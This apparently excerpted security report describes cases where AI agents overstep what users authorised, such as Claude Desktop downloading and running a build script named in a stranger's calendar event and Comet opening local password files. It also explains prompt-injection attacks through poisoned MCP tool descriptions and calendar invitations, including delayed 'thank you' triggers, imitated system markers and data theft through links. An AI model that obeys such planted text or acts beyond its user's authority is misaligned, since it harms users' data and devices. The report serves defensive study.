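1. A model receives the tool's name, its code and any helper functions, and summarises what the code does. It does not see the description.
2. The model compares this summary with the description. If the description contains an action or requirement that the summary does not support, the tool counts as poisoned.

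The poisoned calculator would fail this test, because nothing in its code needs the files that its description demands.

To test the method, the researchers inserted attack text from earlier benchmarks into honest descriptions and left the code unchanged. With Qwen3-14B, the best of five small open models, the method classified 93.8 percent of the 503 tools correctly. Flagging every tool would have scored 75 percent, because three quarters of them were poisoned. The method missed 3.5 percent of the poisoned tools and flagged 12.7 percent of the honest ones, although the counts in the paper's error analysis differ slightly from these rates.

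Error rates varied widely between models. Phi-4 flagged 31.0 percent of the honest tools, and the older Vicuna-7B missed 98.1 percent of the poisoned ones. In two of Qwen3-14B's failures, the checking model partly followed the planted instructions and did not return a usable verdict, which the researchers counted as a miss. A real system could treat a missing verdict as a warning, but these cases show that a checking model is also exposed to injection.

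Almost all the false alarms occurred because the description overstated what the code did. This was partly because some code in the benchmark only simulated its output, but real tools have the same problem. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They found mismatches in 9.93 percent of the tools and in at least one tool on 35 percent of the servers. Overclaiming was the most common type. For example, one tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

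Shi and colleagues counted mismatches regardless of the developer's intent, and they attribute many to ordinary causes such as outdated documentation. A host that blocked every mismatched tool would therefore block about one in ten tools, many of which are just poorly documented.

DCIChecker also checks for behaviour that the description leaves out, which Song and colleagues' prompts do not cover. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 percent of the mismatches. The hidden recipient in `postmark-mcp` was an undeclared side effect, so this kind of check could have caught it.

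DCIChecker asks a model once whether the description and code agree and once whether they conflict, then uses a third prompt to settle any disagreement. On 400 hand-checked tools, the first question alone found 47.2 percent of the mismatches, while the full procedure found 97.5 percent. The sample inflates the second figure because half its tools were ones the checker had already flagged. Of the 200 tools it had passed, 5 were mismatched. If that rate held for all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380 mismatches, and its detection rate was closer to 83 percent.

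Code comparison is impossible for a remote server that does not publish its source, and even published source may differ from what the server runs. The comparison also fails if the attacker makes the code match the description. Song and colleagues assumed that the code was benign, and they acknowledge that a tool passes if its description openly matches its harmful behaviour. Misleading comments in the code might also cause the checking model to miss a mismatch. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries make the comparison part of admitting a server, which would spare each user from obtaining and analysing the code.

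### What an approval screen must show

When a check is inconclusive, the user has to decide, and their consent means little if the approval screen leaves out part of what the model will read. A screen that shows only a tool's name and main description would hide the malicious parts of Rashidi's session-checking and test-running tools. The screen has to show the full text of the definition, including parameter descriptions and default values. It should also name the server beside each tool, since two servers can both offer a tool called `read_file`.

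Rashidi recommends that the host either display a placeholder for each invisible character in a tool definition or refuse the definition until the publisher removes those characters. A placeholder shows the user that there is hidden text, even though they may not be able to read it. Long runs of spaces also need to be visible, because they can push text off the screen, as they did in the WhatsApp attack.

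When a definition changes, the screen should mark what was added and removed since the version the user last approved. Shen and colleagues warn that a publisher can turn a harmless tool into a malicious one through small changes that each look unimportant. If the host accepted some of those changes without asking the user, comparing against the version it last received would show only the most recent change.

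None of this helps a user who approves without reading. Ameur and colleagues expect that even their 645 questions over 21 months would encourage people to approve without reading, though they did not test their rule on users. Still, the approval screen may be the user's only chance to object, since *When Neither Side Confirms* found that 16 of 25 applications had no approval step for individual calls.

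### What current clients check

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed what happens when an approved tool's input schema widens. They tested some products with a server that removed a restriction on reading files and added an argument for an outside web address, but kept the tool's name and description the same. For the other products, they read the source code or the documentation.

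| Product | Evidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP kits for TypeScript and Python | Test and source code | The new definition takes effect without a warning |
| Vercel AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications | Test and source code | The same by default; an optional check reports any change |
| Visual Studio Code | Source code | The approval survives because it is tied to the tool's name |
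| Claude Code | Documentation | The tool list refreshes, and permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Unknown |
| Cursor | Documentation | Unknown |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2, a security scanner | Test and source code | No warning, because it hashes only the description |

In the survey, none of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked the user to approve the widened tool again. The survey did not test a change to the description alone. In Visual Studio Code, an approval tied to the tool's name would presumably remain valid after such a change too. The scanner mcp-scan could detect such a change until its developers removed the feature in version 0.4.6.

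In November 2025, Huang and colleagues registered tools with obviously malicious descriptions in seven clients to test whether the clients scanned them. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Langflow did not validate the descriptions at all. Cline and Gemini CLI had partial checks, and Cline warned users about suspected injections. Claude Desktop still refused to read private files, despite instructions to do so in a calculator tool's description. Huang and colleagues credited that refusal to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so users could not count on it with a weaker model.

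## How a calendar invitation carries instructions to an assistant

A calendar tool can pass every check on its definition and code and still give an agent an attacker's instructions, because it is designed to return text that other people have written in the user's events.

### Why a calendar suits an attacker

Outsiders can write to a calendar by design, and some settings add their events before the user accepts them. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three options:

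- "From everyone" automatically adds any invitation sent directly to the user's address.
- "Only if the sender is known" automatically adds invitations from the user's contacts, members of the same organisation and people the user has dealt with before. Other invitations arrive only as emails.
- "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds an event only after the user has responded.

The "known sender" option keeps out most strangers, but not a colleague, a former client or someone who has broken into one of their accounts. Google also warns that the option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, suggest that this warning could discourage people from choosing it. Even the strictest option only keeps the event off the calendar. The invitation still arrives by email, where an assistant that reads the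 mailbox may find the same text.

Outlook creates a calendar entry when an invitation arrives by email, and the entry used to remain even if security staff later deleted the email. Since November 2025, "Hard Delete", one of several ways staff can remove a message, has also removed the calendar entry, according to *Strengthening calendar security through enhanced remediation* (nithinnara, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog. The change does not cover entries users add themselves from a calendar file.

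Some organisations have tightened their settings. Grossi announced in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* (March 2026) that Brown University was replacing its default, "From everyone", with known senders because phishing through calendars was rising worldwide. Brown lets individuals change it back, since the new setting is inconvenient for people who often meet outsiders.

The assistant reads more of a calendar event than the user does. A person checking the week mostly looks at titles and times. The security company Miggo reports in *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* that Gemini, Google's assistant, also reads the guest list and the full description. An attacker can also make an event harder for the user to notice. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* explains that Gemini's interface displayed five events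 and hid the rest behind a "Show more" button, although the model had read them all.

### Delivery, dormancy, trigger and action

A calendar attack has four stages:

1. The attacker delivers the instructions by sending an invitation, and the event enters the calendar.
2. The instructions lie dormant. They are only stored text, and no model has read them.
3. The user triggers the attack by asking something that makes the assistant retrieve the event, such as "What's on this week?"
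4. The assistant acts on the instructions, using the user's permissions.

The stages can be days or weeks apart, and each needs different defences. For instance, calendar settings affect only delivery, and a confirmation dialog affects only the action.

The attack can also fail between stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides prompt injection attacks into steps like those of conventional malware, and it classifies the persistence of one such attack on Gemini as dependent on retrieval. The assistant reads the event only if the user asks about the right dates, and the attack can fail even then.

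For these attacks to work, the victim has to ask the assistant about the calendar, but does not have to click a link, open a file or accept the invitation. The attacks are often called "zero-click", which does not quite fit because the term normally means that the victim does not have to do anything. Miggo described its own attack as needing no "direct user interaction", although it began with the user asking about their schedule. Nassi and colleagues used "1/2-click", reasoning that people check their meetings several times a day anyway.

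The victim makes no mistake, so warning people about suspicious links would not prevent the attack. A true zero-click attack would require an assistant that processes incoming text without a user's request. Nassi and colleagues expect such attacks and cite Apple Intelligence, which automatically summarises notifications of new messages, but did not test it.

### The Gemini study

Nassi and colleagues, two academics and a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, attacked three of Google's assistants: Gemini's web app, its mobile app, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts. They reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August.

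The victim in their threat model is a private individual who uses Gmail and Google Calendar. The attacker knows the victim's email address and can send an invitation or an email, but has no special hardware or expertise in attacking language models. The attacker may be a stranger, but the researchers also considered a jealous spouse, a boss or a former friend, all of whom Google Calendar would probably treat as known senders.

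In the calendar attacks, the instructions were in the event's title. The title began with text that imitated the end of the calendar's output. It then gave Gemini a role to play, an action to take and a word to wait for, and ended with an imitation of the marker that precedes a user's message. This probably exploits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Invariant Labs had needed a similar trick for its WhatsApp message.

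The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each:

| Class | What happens | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The planted text changes what the assistant tells the user in that conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The assistant saves the planted text to its memory, where it affects later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
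| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | The text causes a different agent to act | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

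The evidence is thinner for disinformation, phishing and worms. For disinformation, the researchers relied on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger. For phishing, they relied on their spam experiment, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it, and noted that the link could just as easily lead to a fake login page. They described how a worm could combine their method of stealing emails with automatic forwarding to the victim's contacts, but did not report releasing one, even among their own accounts.

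The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android, where the assistant had permission to launch them. In one attack, Gemini opened a link to the attacker's Zoom meeting, and the phone joined and streamed video from its camera. In another, Gemini opened a web page, and the attacker estimated the user's location from the phone's IP address.

### How a "thank you" started another agent

In Gemini's design, an orchestrator model talks to the user, plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and so on. Each agent's context is private, and the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, a rule that should have stopped a calendar event from opening a window in the user's home.

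Nassi and colleagues got around this by delaying the action:

1. The user asks about upcoming meetings, and the orchestrator starts the calendar agent.
2. The calendar agent returns the list of events, including the malicious title.
3. The title is now in the orchestrator's context. It contains an instruction to do nothing until the user says something like "thanks".
4. Gemini lists the meetings as usual.
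5. The user says "thank you".
6. The orchestrator starts the smart-home agent, which opens the window.

No agent had broken the rule, since the orchestrator itself started the smart-home agent. The rule limited which component could start an agent, but not whose text could influence that decision. The calendar agent's private context didn't prevent the attack either, because the attack needed only the agent's output, and a calendar agent has to output event titles to be useful.

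The delay also made the action look like a response to the user, because the latest message in the conversation was the user's by the time the window opened. A check that ran only while Gemini was retrieving the events would have covered only an ordinary calendar request.

Some attacks depended on the user replying politely, but the one that deleted an event did not. Its trigger was any English word of more than two letters, so almost any reply would have worked. It also needed no second agent, because the calendar agent can delete events itself.

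### Stealing the titles of meetings

The theft of meeting titles combined a delayed action with a way to send data out. The researchers sent the victim two invitations. The first contained an instruction to begin any answer about the calendar with a link, labelled as a source, whose web address included the names of the day's events. The second contained an instruction to open that link when the user said thanks. The attack then went as follows:

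1. The user asks about their meetings.
2. The calendar agent returns the real events along with the two malicious titles.
3. Gemini writes the link, with the names of the meetings in its address, and then lists the events.
4. The user thanks Gemini.
5. The orchestrator starts the agent that controls the phone's apps, which opens the link in the browser.
6. The browser requests the page from the attacker's server, and the server logs the address.

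The logged address contained the titles of six meetings. The request for the page had already delivered this data, so the page's content didn't matter. Gemini alone met all three of Willison's conditions, because it could see private events, read text from strangers and open a web address.

The plan was split between two invitations. One led Gemini to write a link and the other led it to open one, so someone who examined only one invitation might not have recognised a theft. The user could have noticed something wrong, because the strange link was on the screen before they said thanks. A filter on web addresses could also have stopped the attack at that point.

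### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each threat's impact and likelihood, then looked up its risk in a table that combines the two.

The impact is the worst of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm, each on a scale from negligible to critical. Opening the windows counts as critical, for example, because someone could take pictures of the user at home, although its safety rating is only severe. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The researchers describe most of the attacks in a way that gives these scores:

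| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | A computer science graduate could do it |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | The attack can take place at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation time | 3 | Less than a day |
| User interaction | 2 | The victim makes a common request |

The average is 15/6 = 2.5, just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". The only exception is phishing, which scores 0 for user interaction because the victim also has to enter their details on the fake page. This lowers its average to about 2.2, or "likely".

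This "likelihood" measures how easy an attack is to attempt. None of the six factors reflects how often Gemini followed the injected instructions, so an attack that worked once in 100 attempts would score the same as one that always worked. Since 13 of the 14 threats have the same likelihood, the ranking depends almost entirely on the researchers' judgements of impact, some of which are debatable. For example, the researchers rated deleting an event as minor because the user can easily restore it, but a user who doesn't notice in time could miss a job interview.

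According to the paper, 73 percent of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but its itemised list rates only ten of 14, or 71 percent, at that level. The figures probably differ because the paper's summary table has two rows for video streaming, which the researchers demonstrated on two assistants. Counting both rows gives 11 out of 15, or 73 percent, and the abstract of the researchers' talk *Invitation Is All You Need!* also mentions 15 exploitations.

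The paper also gives a much lower "residual risk", between very low and medium, for an assistant with five further protections:

- Agents share only their output with the orchestrator.
- Only the orchestrator can start agents, and using several tools in response to one message requires the user's confirmation.
- Fixed rules check what goes into and out of each agent, for instance for offensive words or for the @ sign that calls up an agent.
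- After reading outside data, the assistant cannot start other agents or apps without confirmation.
- The system compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ.

The researchers estimated the residual risk without building this system or attacking it. They assumed that defeating it would take AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. This lowered the average score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack stops being "unlikely". If any one factor had scored a point higher, the average would have been 1.33, and six of the 14 threats would have remained at high risk according to the researchers' table.

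The first protection and part of the second also resemble rules that Gemini already had when the delayed attacks succeeded. Limiting how many tools the assistant can use in response to one message would not have helped much either, since in those attacks the second action came after a later message. Most of the estimated improvement must therefore come from the other three. The most promising of these is asking for confirmation after the assistant has read outside data, because it does not rely on recognising an attack. However, users would face many more questions.

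### Google's layered defences

Google asked for 90 days to prepare a response before the researchers published. In June 2025, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five layers of protection around Gemini, in addition to training the model itself on attacks:

1. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other data, and remove what they find before Gemini answers.
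2. Reminders placed around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task and ignore instructions in the data.
3. Gemini does not load images from outside addresses, and it removes suspicious links from its answers.
4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
5. When a defence has stopped an attack, the user sees a notice with a link to more information.

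The first two layers depend on a model's judgement, and an attacker can try to find wording that gets past them. If both fail, the confirmation step would still give the user a chance to stop a "thank you" from opening a window, provided that Google has put that action on the list and the user reads the question. The final layer only informs users about failed attacks.

Google's statement in the paper calls the researchers' techniques "theoretical", although they were used to attack Google's working products. It also credits the researchers with helping Google find and stop a new kind of attack. Google added confirmations for actions that affect Workspace data (email, documents and calendar), other apps or devices, and improved its detection of suspicious links. It then reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences held. It did not publish success rates, and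 outsiders cannot tell how many variations it tried or how different they were.

Google now treats defending against prompt injection as continuous work. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (April 2026) wrote that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of each and uses them to retrain its classifiers and Gemini.

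Retraining takes time, so Google also has a central policy engine that applies fixed rules, including rules on which tools Gemini may use in succession. Staff can change these rules quickly, for instance to block text that matches a known attack. Such a block is a temporary defense, because an attacker can get around it by rewording the text. Gavish reports that hardening the model has made attacks succeed less often without making the model worse at ordinary tasks, but gives no figures.

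### Private meetings copied into a new event

Miggo found a way past Google's detection without using specialised processors or fake system markers. Google had fixed the problem by the time SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the finding on 19 January.

Miggo put its instructions in the description of an event instead of the title. They told Gemini to respond to any question about the calendar by summarising all the meetings on a particular Saturday, creating a new event with that summary as its description, and telling the user that the time was free. When the user asked whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini did all three, but the user saw only the answer that the time was free.

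The new event carried the stolen data. According to Miggo, many companies' calendar settings allowed the attacker to see the event and read the summary, which included meetings the user had marked as private. The attack therefore needed no link, email or outside server, and a filter on web addresses would not have caught it.

The attack worked only if the attacker could see the victim's calendar. The attacker would usually be a colleague or someone else the victim shares it with, who may already know when the victim is busy and what many of the meetings are about. The attacker gained the content of private meetings, which could still be serious if, for example, a manager's calendar included meetings about planned redundancies.

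Google already had a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but these instructions got past it. Miggo says this was because they looked like something a user might ask for. They used the first person, as if the user were asking for help with a routine chore. Summarising meetings and creating events are normal tasks for a calendar assistant, and the text contained no suspicious address or talk of passwords. The harm depended on who wrote the instructions and who could read the new event, neither of which is apparent from the wording.

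This is close to the situation Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, in which an attack and a legitimate request look the same. But here the application had information that could have separated them, namely that the text came from an event's description and that somebody other than the user had created the event. A rule that event descriptions may never cause Gemini to create events would have stopped the attack, however innocent the wording. Miggo likewise recommends that defences track where data came from. Such a rule has a drawback, since a user may want the assistant to act on a description, for instance by booking the room a colleague's invitation asks for.

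Miggo did not explain why Gemini created the event without asking the user. Google's published example of an action that requires confirmation was deleting an event, and creating one probably seemed less risky. Adding an event to one's own calendar is easy to undo, but it can also send a message to anyone else who can see the calendar.

Nassi and colleagues based their estimate of residual risk on the assumption that an attacker would need months of work and a cluster of processors. Miggo's finding weakens that assumption, because its attack needed only a few sentences of plain English. The finding does not refute the estimate, because Google's defences were not the five that Nassi and colleagues had proposed. Some of Google's defences may also not have been fully in place. Miggo's instructions referred to Saturday 19 July, which matches the 2025 calendar, so the test probably took place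 that summer. In June, Google had written that it was still rolling out its classifiers.

### Other assistants and other messages

Eito Miyamura demonstrated a similar attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT in September 2025, SecurityWeek reported. Miyamura sent a calendar invitation with instructions to search the victim's inbox for sensitive information and email it to the attacker. The victim did not have to accept the invitation. The attack began when they asked ChatGPT to look at their calendar and help them prepare for the day. Because ChatGPT emailed the data, the attacker didn't need to share a calendar with the victim, unlike in Miggo's attack.

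SafeBreach later showed that Gemini could also be hijacked through ordinary text messages. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes this second study, in which the instructions arrived through SMS, Signal or any other messaging app. As with the invitations, the assistant took actions that the user had not authorised. Changing calendar settings after the first study would not have protected users from the second attack.

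An attack can also expose calendar data without using an invitation. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, that exposed meeting details, emails, files and login codes. The attack required the victim to click one link, which contained the instructions for Copilot.

### What criminals are doing with invitations

Criminals have started to use calendar invitations on a large scale, but the campaigns security companies have described targeted people rather than assistants. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a few thousand malicious invitation emails in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Another company, Sublime Security, recorded about 15 times as many in the first half of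 September as in all of August.

Most of the campaigns that Check Point identified led victims to a fake Microsoft login page. Sublime described a case in which an invitation sent from a Gmail account led to a download that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. These attacks relied on a person clicking a link.

These campaigns still matter for assistants because they show that the delivery stage works. One of Sublime's engineers warned that a security filter can quarantine the invitation email while the event still appears on the calendar. A user might then open the event and click its link. An assistant with access to the calendar would read the event as part of a routine request.

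Criminals are also writing text for AI models to read. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools to attack agents this way. In October, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions, designed to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

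Criminals already send calendar invitations, and adding such instructions to them would take little extra work. Victims would also find the attack hard to detect. In Miggo's test, the user got a plausible answer to an ordinary question, and the only trace was a new calendar event.

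## When calendar text reaches more powerful tools

In the attacks on Gemini, the assistant used tools that Google had chosen for it. People who assemble their own agent can connect a calendar to much more powerful tools, such as one that runs commands on their computer. Each tool may be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can read a stranger's text in the calendar and run commands because of it. The sender of an invitation can then do whatever the most powerful connected tool allows.

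Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same problem in browsers with a built-in agent. Each tool moves data between zones that deserve different levels of trust, and weak controls often open unintended paths. Approving tools one at a time does not reveal these paths, because their number grows faster than the number of tools. A user who approves ten tools allows 90 possible paths (10 × 9) from one tool's output to a call to another.

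### A calendar event that led Claude to run a program

The security company LayerX published the best-known example on 9 February 2026. It concerned extensions for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. These extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* points out that, unlike browser extensions, they run without a sandbox. The attack went as follows:

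1. The user has connected Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, which can run commands on the computer.
2. An event called "Task Management" contains two plain instructions: download a code project from a public website, and run its build script. A build script normally turns source code into a working program, but it can contain any command.
3. The user asks Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it".
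4. Claude reads the event, downloads the project and runs the script without asking for confirmation.

Whoever wrote the script could therefore do anything on the computer that the user could. LayerX looked for the most generic event that would work and did not disguise the instructions. LayerX calls the attack reliable but gives no success rate.

LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale for security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, LayerX's principal researcher, Roy Paz, assigned the score himself. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* argues for 7.6 to 8.0. It compares the flaw with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that scored 10 because an attacker only had to send a request. In Claude's case, the user must first enable the calendar connector, which is off by default,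 install a command tool separately, and ask Claude to act.

A score of 10 seems too high, because under version 3 of CVSS an attack that needs the user's participation can score at most 9.6. Most of Geordie AI's further reduction reflects how unusual the setup is, which affects how many people are at risk more than how badly an attack would hurt them. LayerX reported more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but it did not say how many of those users had connected both a calendar and a command tool, so its figures don't show how many are at risk.

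### Anthropic's reasons for not fixing it

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) has the fullest version of its reasons, from the spokesperson Jennifer Martinez:

- Claude Desktop's MCP integration is a local development tool, and users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them.
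- The attack works only if the user has intentionally installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts".
- Users should be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software.
- The user's configuration and the computer's existing security controls determine where the security boundary lies.
- Prompt injection affects all language models, and Anthropic is working on it along with the rest of the industry.

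The point about prompts is the strongest. It would explain why Claude did not ask before running the script, and LayerX's report does not mention the setting. But a user who lets Claude run commands without asking has not agreed to let strangers choose the commands. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a command tool unless the user has given informed consent at least once. In this case the user had approved each tool separately but had not agreed to let data pass from the calendar to the command tool.

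The comparison with third-party software is weaker. Choosing software carefully protects against a malicious extension, but here both tools worked as advertised, and the attacker was the person who wrote the calendar event.

Outside experts disagreed about whether Anthropic could have done more. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, told CSO Online that chaining actions is the purpose of an agent, so companies should control which extensions they deploy. Geordie AI considered three fixes: ending automatic chaining, separating the tools' privileges, and building reliable defences against injection. It concluded that the first two would destroy useful functions and that nobody knows how to do the third.

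Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code but released the extensions without one. He also blamed the lack of a confirmation step between the calendar and the command tool. Adding one would be a more modest fix than the three that Geordie AI rejected, and it would have given the user a chance to stop the attack without preventing all tool chaining. Geordie AI itself recommends that a person always decide whether an agent may run code.

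Anthropic does accept some reports about its extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Koi found three of Anthropic's own extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, vulnerable to injection. Koi submitted the flaws through Anthropic's reporting programme, and they were rated 8.9, or high severity. Anthropic may have treated these flaws differently because they were in extensions it supplied, whereas LayerX's attack depended on a combination the user had made.

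Later cases suggest that Anthropic has kept to this position. In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that Anthropic had classed a similar attack on Claude's Chrome extension as "informative" and that the attack still worked. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a web page had led Claude Code to run an attacker's program and that Anthropic said the behaviour was as designed.

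Anthropic is withdrawing Dispatch, a feature with a related problem, which lets people send work to Claude Desktop from a phone or browser. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed in November that a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer. Weizman notes that other Claude features still let the web control an agent on the user's machine.

### What the user had authorised

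LayerX attributes the failure to Claude's interpretation of "take care of it". It argues that a human assistant would have understood this as a request to resolve scheduling conflicts. The attack could be an injection, an over-broad reading of a vague request, or both, depending on who had authorised what.

| | In LayerX's test |
|---|---|
| What the user authorised | Reading the latest events, and some unspecified work to deal with them |
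| What the event's author could authorise | Nothing on the user's computer; an author can set the details of their own meeting and can ask for things, which the user may refuse |
| What Claude inferred | That the steps in the event were the work the user meant, and that it could use any available tool to carry them out |

Claude read the request too broadly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a useful principle for such requests: an agent should work out which steps would help but "not invent new authority". Running software from an address the user had never mentioned goes well beyond managing a calendar.

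But the vague request does not fully explain what went wrong. If the user had written the event as a reminder to update and build their own project, Claude's actions would have been what the user wanted, even with the same request, event wording and tool calls. *DefenseComposer* (2026) makes a similar point about testing. A call that modifies a file can be a step in the user's task or in the attacker's, so the paper's evaluation records such calls separately from whether the attack succeeded.

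The reminder and the attack differ in who wrote the event. Claude treated the event author's instructions as if the user had given them, so this is an injection as well as an over-broad reading, even though the wording contains no trick.

LayerX did not report a test in which Claude was given the same event but asked only to list the week's appointments, so it is unclear how much the vague request contributed. If Claude still ran the script in that test, the vagueness would have made little difference.

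The case also shows a limit of training models to rank instructions by source. As *On Task, Off Track* (2026) explains, the ranking determines which instruction the model follows when two conflict. In LayerX's test there was no obvious conflict, because the user had not specified the work and the event appeared to specify it.

A user can also give an event's author some authority, for instance by saying "do what Anna asks in the invitation". That could reasonably cover booking a room, but not running a program. When a request is as vague as "take care of it", the agent can take only the actions the user would clearly expect and ask about anything else.

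The question has to contain enough information for the user to decide. The *Lifecycle* survey recommends describing the actual effect of an action instead of asking "continue?". In LayerX's case, a good question would have included the code's address, the fact that the code would run on the user's computer, and the name of the event's creator.

### Accepting a meeting in Comet

Paz told CSO Online that Anthropic's competitors were more careful. He had tested Microsoft's Copilot and two agentic browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Agentic browsers can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Paz said all three ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. His colleague Eyal Arazi added that taking over a browser does not give an attacker access to the computer's files.

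Comet was already a counterexample to both claims. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that the researchers reported to Perplexity on 22 October 2025 and Zenity (2026) announced publicly on 3 March:

1. The attacker sends an invitation to a job interview. Its description begins with a believable agenda, followed by a long run of blank lines.
2. Below the blank lines is text that imitates a button, along with notes in the format Comet uses for its own internal reminders. According to the notes, the normal button for accepting is broken, and accepting the meeting involves opening links and files.
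3. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting.
4. Comet opens the attacker's website in the background, while the user still sees the calendar.
5. The website has a real button for accepting the meeting, which leads to the folders on the user's computer. Instructions in Hebrew present what follows as a treasure hunt.
6. Comet searches the folders and opens a file of passwords, which were dummies in this test. It then loads a web address that includes the file's contents, and the attacker's server records the address.

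In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after the data had been sent. When Comet worked entirely in the background, it gave no warning.

The researchers used Hebrew because it made the safeguards easier to evade, which fits Shaikh and Montaruli's results for tool descriptions in Chinese and German. The researchers did not publish a success rate. They refined the invitation by sending versions between two of their own accounts until it worked with many different requests. A real attacker could practise the same way and then send the victim a single invitation.

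Comet's access to local files was not a bug in itself, since ordinary browsers can also display files on the user's computer. But ordinary browsers do this only when the user asks, while Comet could do it whenever it determined that the task required it. The attacker therefore had to get Comet to treat opening local files as part of the task.

### Intent collision

Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision". The agent merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into one plan and has no reliable way to tell them apart. In the Comet attack, the malicious steps appeared to be the way to complete the user's task.

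Checking only whether each step serves the user's request would therefore offer limited protection. The invitation changed how Comet interpreted the request, so opening files looked relevant. The poisoned calculator's description worked the same way, presenting private files as necessary for adding two numbers.

The request in LayerX's test was vague, but the user asked Comet for a specific action, accepting a meeting. Advice to phrase requests more carefully would therefore not have prevented this attack. A fixed rule that blocks access to local files while Comet accepts a meeting could prevent it without interfering with the user's request, because that task never requires searching the computer for passwords.

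Researchers have also used intent collision without a calendar. SecurityWeek describes a test in which a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post led Atlas to a malicious page, and from there to WhatsApp, where Atlas sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts.

### Blocking local files in code

Perplexity responded by adding a rule to the browser's code that stops the agent, but not the user, from opening local file addresses. Zenity Labs calls this rule a "hard boundary". Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, which Zenity Labs calls a "soft boundary".

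Because the rule is enforced in code, it works however the attacker words the invitation. The text may still convince the agent that it must complete a treasure hunt to accept a meeting, but the browser will still refuse to open the address.

However, the rule must cover every way of writing a local address. Perplexity issued the first version of the rule on 23 January 2026. Four days later, the researchers reported that they could get around it with a prefix that makes a browser display a page's source code. Perplexity released another patch on 11 February, and the researchers confirmed on 13 February that it worked.

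Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a second bypass after that confirmation. It added an ending to a local address to make it look like the address of a PDF or a web page. Zenity reported the bypass to Perplexity but does not say whether Perplexity has fixed it. In August, Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* also reported that Zenity had bypassed the block twice.

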